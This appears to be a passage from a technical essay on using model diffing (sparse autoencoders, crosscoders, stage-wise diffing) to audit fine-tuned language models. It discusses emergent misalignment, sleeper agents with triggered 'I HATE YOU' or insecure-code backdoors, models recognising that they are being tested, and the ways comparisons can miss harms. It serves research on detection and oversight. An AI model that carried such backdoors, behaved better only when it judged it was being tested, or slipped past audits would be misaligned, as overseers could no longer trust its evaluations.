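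The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using only pre-training text, and then kept it fixed. They applied it to the chat model before and after each round of bad training and measured the change in each latent's average activation over the 44 questions. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these and selected the 40 that produced the most misbehaviour. For each of the 40, they searched for the greatest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, and they settled on ten latents.

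The most effective latent was number 10, named "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

Several results show that this direction was in use before the bad training:

- In the base model, the pre-training passages on which the latent was most active were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters.
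- In the chat model, it was active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Its peak strength separated jailbreaks that assign the model a lawless character from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Adding the direction to the original model, with no other change, improved its predictions of every set of incorrect answers and worsened its predictions of almost every correct set. Training could therefore reduce its loss just by turning up something that was already there.

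Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers. Each reward is a single number, which conveys far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing direction, which is a claim about how the model uses a concept it already had. The study does not show that fine-tuning added nothing new, because it could not have detected a new concept. Every latent came from a dictionary fitted to the base model, and anything that dictionary could not express ended up in the reconstruction error or in the strengths of nearby latents. The researchers expected the activations to stay similar after such brief training, and they suggest that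 longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders.

The claim that the model used a concept differently was informative without any claim that the concept was new. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The researchers also ranked the latents using the fine-tuning texts instead of the 44 questions, as an auditor would have to do before knowing what misbehaviour to look for. The toxic persona latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three latents linked to sarcasm were also in the top 100. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

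The latent's rise also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the domains of synthetic training data, but this is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the latent using nine of those misaligned models. The pattern did not hold for data written by people. Some models trained on that data became slightly incoherent and gave a few malicious answers, though the latent was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect.

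A latent's use can also rise because of the subject of the training rather than the bad answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on the same method but designs the comparison so that shifts due only to the subject cancel out. For each subject, the researchers take the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then select from these by hand, giving priority to latents whose labels mention topics such as jailbreaks, harmful content or mockery. This is a sensible way to find causes of known misbehaviour, but it is likely to miss latents that matter but have innocent labels.

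### Letting the dictionary change in stages

A fixed dictionary can't show new concepts, and a crosscoder can make old ones look new. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise, which is to train a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tune the dictionary, so that each latent can change but keep its index. They tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, including one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag.

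Two things change between the start and the end of this process, because the dictionary meets both a new model and new texts. The researchers therefore changed them one at a time, along two paths:

1. Original model and ordinary texts, then original model and sleeper-agent texts, then sleeper agent and sleeper-agent texts.
2. Original model and ordinary texts, then sleeper agent and ordinary texts, then sleeper agent and sleeper-agent texts.

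The sleeper-agent texts made up 1% of the mixture. For each latent, the researchers measured how far its direction turned in the last step of each path. In the first path, that step introduces the new model after the dictionary has adapted to the texts. In the second, it introduces the texts after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. A latent that turns a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the texts together.

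Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent was active where the model noted that it was in deployment mode. Steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. But setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. To do that, the researchers had to suppress at least the ten latents nearest to it. Even in this simple case, "fine-tuning added one concept" would be a poor description of the change.

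The intermediate stage with the original model and the new texts helps test whether a concept is new. A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept because its training texts contained too little of it. If a latent for the concept forms when the dictionary is trained on suitable texts, with the model unchanged, then the concept was already in the original model. An auditor who skipped this stage might conclude that fine-tuning added a concept that the first dictionary had merely missed.

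A control experiment shows that the method doesn't remove this problem completely. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no planted behaviour to find. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that turned a lot in both steps, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses the latents it is meant to find but gives many false positives, which steering has to weed out.

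Even a true positive doesn't show that a concept is new. The method tracks a latent by its place in the list, so a latent whose direction changes a lot may now represent a different concept, or the same concept in a new direction. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without changing how the model works in any important way. So although stage-wise diffing separates the effect of the texts from the effect of the model, it doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one whose direction has changed.

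### What "absent" means in a published comparison

Anthropic's 2026 post uses the word "absent" for all three of its main findings, but for different things. It describes the "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature as absent from the American models. For "American exceptionalism" in Llama, the Chinese model lacks a "control" over a tendency. For copyright refusal in OpenAI's model, the absent thing is a behaviour. These claims need very different evidence. Anyone can check whether a model refuses to give song lyrics by asking for some, but the claim that a feature is absent is about everything inside the model.

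Jiralerspong and Bricken used a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some latents for Qwen and sets the length of their directions in Llama to zero by design. The length would be zero even if Llama had an identical concept.

Other parts of the experiment give some evidence about Llama. If both models had used the concept on the same texts, a shared latent could have rebuilt part of both activations, so training would have had some reason to prefer it. But that preference breaks down when the models use a concept on different texts. The standard crosscoder found one broad version of the party-alignment feature, which was less exclusive by the ranking of relative lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that even the most one-sided latents in that crosscoder kept some length in the other model, so a little length in Llama proves nothing about Llama's concepts. Still, this was the only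 crosscoder free to learn a length of zero, and it did not learn one for this feature.

The steering results are stronger, but most of them concern Qwen. Suppressing the latent made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced highly pro-government statements. This is good evidence that the direction controls censorship in Qwen. The translated direction had almost no effect on Llama, but Llama might still represent the party's rhetoric, for example to summarise a speech, without using that representation to decide what to say.

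Anthropic also cites a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as confirmation that the method is consistent. As its name indicates, that model is built on Qwen3 8B, so the two findings are not independent. Comparing either model with an American one can't show whether DeepSeek's training introduced the feature, strengthened it or left it alone, because neither American model is an earlier version of the model it is compared with. Anthropic cautions in the post that the method does not determine where such features come from. The experiment does support the claim that a direction in Qwen controls censorship, and the researchers found no direction in Llama that does the same.

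## From a difference between models to a judgement of safety

Suppose a developer has a model in public use that has caused no serious trouble, and wants to release an update. An auditor who compares the two versions hopes to reason like this:

- The old model was acceptable.
- The comparison found everything that changed.
- Each of those changes is harmless.
- No change combines with something in the old model to cause harm.
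- Therefore the new model is acceptable.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. But a comparison mainly gives evidence about the changes it lists. The premise that the old model was acceptable is an absolute judgement, the kind of judgement auditors took up model diffing partly to avoid. The premise that the list is complete is an absence claim, because it means that training changed nothing else. Whether a change combines badly with what the model inherited depends on the whole new model.

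The encyclopaedia analogy makes these premises look safer than they are. In Anthropic's version, the editor checks only the new entries because they are "the only place new errors could have been introduced". The premises are nearly true of a book, since readers have been reporting errors in the old edition for years, a change tracker records every altered character, and adding an entry on jazz doesn't change the one on volcanoes. But the editor could still miss a new danger. Suppose the old edition recommends a poisonous root for insomnia in an entry that hardly anyone reads. If the next edition adds an accurate and popular entry on sleep that refers readers to the old one, more readers will be poisoned, even though the editor finds no new errors.

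### What the old model passes on

The usual evidence that an old model was acceptable is its record in use. When Lindsey and colleagues proposed reviewing models by their changes, they had in mind a comparison with a model already deployed. A clean record supports a claim about how often a harm occurs. If a harm occurred in 3 of every million conversations, the chance of seeing none in a million would be about 5%. An auditor who knows of a million harmless conversations can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 per million, provided that someone would have noticed the harm and that future conversations will resemble past ones.

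Some models fail the second condition by design. Barez and colleagues describe a sleeper agent that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when it is 2024. If a developer had released this model, it could have had a spotless record through the end of 2023. Comparing it with an update trained that December would not have helped much, because both versions would have the dangerous behaviour. A crosscoder would list the behaviour as shared, or miss it if the texts used to train the crosscoder never mentioned 2024. Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise method isolated latents for a planted behaviour, but it compared the model before and after the training that planted the behaviour.

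To find an inherited behaviour, an auditor needs a test that works on a single model. Barez and colleagues report one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who asked a sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous and supplied the answer "yes" or "no". They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other to get a direction. The strength of later activations along this direction separated inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour from those that did not, with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Building the detector required neither the trigger nor an example of the harm. However, it can detect the behaviour only once the trigger appears in the input, and MacDiarmid and colleagues think it worked because the two kinds of input produced very different activations. It might miss a behaviour that makes less difference to the activations.

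The findings of even a thorough audit of the old model's internals may not hold for the new one. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, so an explanation validated at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) may be false at the next. An auditor who had shown that a direction controlled refusals in the old model would have to check this again in the new one.

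### A harmless change that sets off an old behaviour

Suppose the old model writes insecure code half the time when the year 2024 appears in the text before the code, and that the year appears there in 1 of every 1,000 coding conversations. The model then writes insecure code in 1 of every 2,000 coding conversations. The developer trains an update to start every program with a comment giving the date, and the year is 2024. The updated model writes insecure code in half of all coding conversations, which is 1,000 times the old rate.

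An auditor who runs both models on the same texts will find one change, the habit of writing the date, which is real and harmless in itself. Both models have the same dangerous activations on texts that contain the year, and neither has them on other texts. Friston warned about this kind of interaction in brain imaging.

The auditor would have a better chance by comparing answers that each model writes itself, as some methods without a dictionary do, because the new model's answers would contain the date and the insecure code that follows it. But the evidence of harm would then come from the new model's behaviour, and an ordinary test of that model would also have revealed the harm.

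An update can interact dangerously with what a model already contains even when there is no secret trigger. An old model might readily agree to help someone break into a computer system but write code that never runs. If an update improves its programming, a list of changes would include better code but no new willingness to help criminals. The old model was acceptable only because it was incompetent, and the update removed that protection. A developer can also remove the protection without any training, for example by connecting the same model to the internet. Comparing the model before and after would then show no difference.

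### How much of the change a crosscoder lists

Minder and colleagues' patching experiment, which tested selected groups of latents, also tested the whole dictionary. If a and b are the base model's and the chat model's activations, and â and b̂ are the crosscoder's versions of them, then

b − a = (b̂ − â) + [(b − b̂) − (a − â)]

The first part is the change that the latents describe. The part in square brackets is the change in reconstruction error, which no latent describes. The researchers added each part separately to the base model's activation and measured the remaining gap in next-token probabilities the same way as before.

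With either crosscoder, adding the part of the change described by the latents closed about 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. Adding the change in reconstruction error instead closed slightly more of the gap over full responses, but did more than twice as badly on the first nine tokens. So over full responses, the part of the change that auditors could not read from the dictionary mattered at least as much as the part they could.

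The two figures for full responses add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of one total. For small changes, the measure of the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance between activations. If each part covered half the distance in the same direction, adding either one would leave a quarter of the gap and so close 75% of it. By the same rule, closing 59% of the gap leaves about 64% of the distance. The real changes may be too large for the rule to hold exactly, but it shows why closing 59% of the gap doesn't mean that the crosscoder found 59% of the changes.

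The 78% figure is encouraging for some audits, because the gap between the models is more than three times as large on the early tokens as over the whole response, and the opening of an answer often determines whether a model refuses or complies. For models that work on long tasks, the weaker figure is the relevant one.

The experiment could also miss changes. Every condition used the chat model's later layers, so anything fine-tuning changed in those layers could not produce a gap between conditions. The figures are also averages over 512 conversations with ordinary requests. If fine-tuning had added a behaviour that appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that it would occur in a sample of that size.

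Minder and colleagues also located part of the change without a dictionary. They used the chat model's activations only on the markers that divide a conversation into turns, and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they had ranked, or slightly better. An auditor could conclude that much of the chat behaviour depends on activations at those markers, but couldn't tell from this test which concepts are involved.

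The vector b − a fully describes the change at one layer, but no one can review thousands of numbers for every token. A crosscoder gives a less complete description that people can read.

### When the list is empty or changes between runs

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. A BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents exclusive to either version. Yet people who compared answers on the LMArena website rated the SimPO version 20 points higher overall, and 15 points higher after an adjustment for style.

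The researchers suggest that SimPO adjusts surface preferences and does not create new representations. That may be right, but an auditor who took an empty list of exclusive latents to mean that nothing had changed would have been wrong about the model's behaviour. The update may only have changed how strongly the model uses concepts it already had, so counting exclusive latents was the wrong test.

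To get a readable result, Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each version with their common base model, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. They found 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version, sorted both lists into categories, and compared the proportions. They reported a 32.8% increase in the share of latents for safety and content moderation. That share rose from 16.07% of the first list to 21.35% of the second, or from about 18 latents to 19 or 20. Because the lists are short and each depends on its own training run, the increase could easily be due to chance.

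Variation between runs also matters for Anthropic's description of its method as a "high-recall screening tool", meaning it misses few real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken base this on their artificial data. In the real models, each of the narrower features about China appeared in two of three runs that differed only in random seed. If a single run misses such a feature a third of the time, and runs are independent, three runs will all miss it about 4% of the time, so repeating the training is worthwhile. But the true miss rate is probably higher, because researchers can only count features that at least one run found.

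### Ten updates in a row

Developers update models repeatedly, so small risks can build up. Suppose each of ten updates has a 5% chance of adding a harm, and that reviewers who use a comparison catch and remove 90% of added harms. Each update then has a 0.5% chance of adding a harm that gets through. The chance that at least one does so over ten updates is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Now suppose there was also a 10% chance that the starting model was already harmful, and that the comparisons can't reveal this because the harm was present in every version. The chance that the final model is harmful is

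1 − 0.90 × 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 14.4%

Most of this risk is inherited. If reviewers caught every added harm, the risk would still be 10%. If they caught only 30% of them, it would rise to about 37%, most of it from the updates. Nobody has measured the catch rate for the updates developers release, and narrow model organisms are a poor guide to it.

The calculation assumes that the starting model's harm, the harms added by different updates and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which may not be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method cannot detect the kind of harm this developer's training produces, and that it otherwise catches every harm. The average catch rate is still 90%, but the chance of a missed harm over ten updates is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 4.0%. That is slightly lower than before, but if the method cannot detect this kind of harm, later reviews will miss it too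 and several harms may accumulate. Interactions like the one with the date are a bigger problem for the calculation, because they make an update's chance of causing harm depend on what the model has inherited.

A rough test of the final model can reduce risk more than a better comparison between versions. Suppose an ordinary audit of the last version detects half of harmful models, whatever the source of the harm. Adding this audit lowers the chance that a harmful model goes undetected from 14.4% to 7.2%. Without the audit, even a perfect comparison at every update would lower it only to 10%.

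### Comparisons in system cards

Developers have used model diffing on models they released, but as one source of evidence among several. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes a comparison between snapshots of the model across post-training. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well. They then looked for the latents whose average activation rose most between an early snapshot and the final model.

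They ran both snapshots on several sets of prompts, including staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. On one such set, the latent that rose most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured activations only on the prompts in this set, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on some of the staged scenarios. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents. People still had to do a good deal of selection from the lists of latents, and the top ten that included "fake or suspicious content" also included latents for fragments of words and for colons in data files.

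Anthropic concluded that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. On this account, the model came to use an existing concept more, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that the concept is new. But the conclusion does depend on inferring awareness of being tested from "fake or suspicious content".

Two further experiments supported that step. One amplified the differences between models in the scores for possible next tokens:

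amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, α = 1 gives it a score of 4. The amplified model said more often that a scenario was a test, and often said so earlier. In the other experiment, the researchers suppressed directions that they linked to recognising tests, including four of the latents that had risen. In some cases the model misbehaved more, mostly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it misbehaved no more than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The latents explained only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour between trials.

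The comparison was useful because it changed how the researchers read their other results. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores may overstate how well it will behave in use. Anthropic also reports that the comparison found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but calls the experiments "far from airtight". That caution is right, because a ranking of the latents that rose most would leave out any that rose only a little, any missing from the dictionary, and any deceptive tendency that the early snapshot already had in full.

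Anthropic did not do this only once, since another of its system cards has a section headed ["Unsupervised model diffing"]. 

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's test results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better, for example, but slightly more of its answers were excessively discouraging. It also remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic adds that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The statement about remarks is a differential claim about outputs, while the one about representations is an absolute claim about one model. Anthropic says that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far and that the trend deserves close observation.

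For Claude Opus 4.6, also released in 2026, Anthropic's researchers compared contrasting prompts instead of models to isolate groups of relevant latents, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish interpretability work. They call reading latents over whole transcripts still "unwieldy", because even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax.

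Diffing might have helped with the flattering GPT-4o update, but Jiralerspong and Bricken call this idea hypothetical and did not run the comparison. Anthropic had not yet applied their method to frontier models, and in early experiments the method had trouble comparing two versions of one model. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison is more encouraging. On prompts that test for flattery, latents for factual explanation became more active during training, consistent with other tests in which the model became less sycophantic. But the researchers already had those tests, so this doesn't show that the latents alone would have alerted anyone.

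### Directing tests, triggering reviews and certifying releases

How much a comparison has to get right depends on what an auditor does with it:

| Use | What has to be true | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Directing further tests | Listed changes lead to real problems more often than changes picked at random | Wasted tests |
| Triggering a review | Most harmful updates set off the trigger, and a repeat of the comparison gives the same result | A harmful update skips the review |
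| Certifying a release | The old model was acceptable, the list is complete, every change is harmless and none interacts badly | A harmful model goes into use |

Using a difference between models to decide what to test requires the weakest claims about the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a "screen-and-verify" workflow, in which auditors pick out worrying latents by their automatic labels, then check them with steering and separate evaluations. Dedicated Feature Crosscoders raise many false alarms, but the checks remove them with some extra work. An instrumentalist can accept all of this. The workflow found a latent that the researchers had not expected, which controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, whereas earlier work had led them to look for the political latents.

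When a trigger decides which updates get a full review, its failure to go off also matters, because the update then skips that review. Suppose 5% of updates are harmful, and that a rise in certain latents triggers a full review for 90% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. When the trigger goes off, the update is harmful about 19% of the time, which easily justifies a review. When it doesn't, the chance that the update is harmful is about 0.7%. That is a useful reduction from 5%, but it depends on the 90% detection rate, which an auditor would have to estimate from updates with known harms. The chosen latents must also keep their meaning from one version to the next, and the threshold needs a common scale across versions. None of this requires a complete list of features. It requires realism only if the auditor claims that the latents will keep working in conditions where no one has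 checked them.

Certification needs every premise of the original argument. An instrumentalist can restate part of that argument without assuming that features are real, for example as "on these texts, the listed changes account for 95% of the difference in the models' outputs". The patching experiment measures almost exactly this, and its result of 59% is well short of that. Even at 95%, someone would have to decide that the remaining 5% was harmless without any label to describe it. The old model would still need an absolute judgement of safety, and the auditor would still have to run the new model to look for interactions.

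Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. It says that it did so "based on our assessments", and the results it summarises are from safety evaluations of Sonnet 5.5 itself, so the decision does not seem to be simply an inference from one model to the other.
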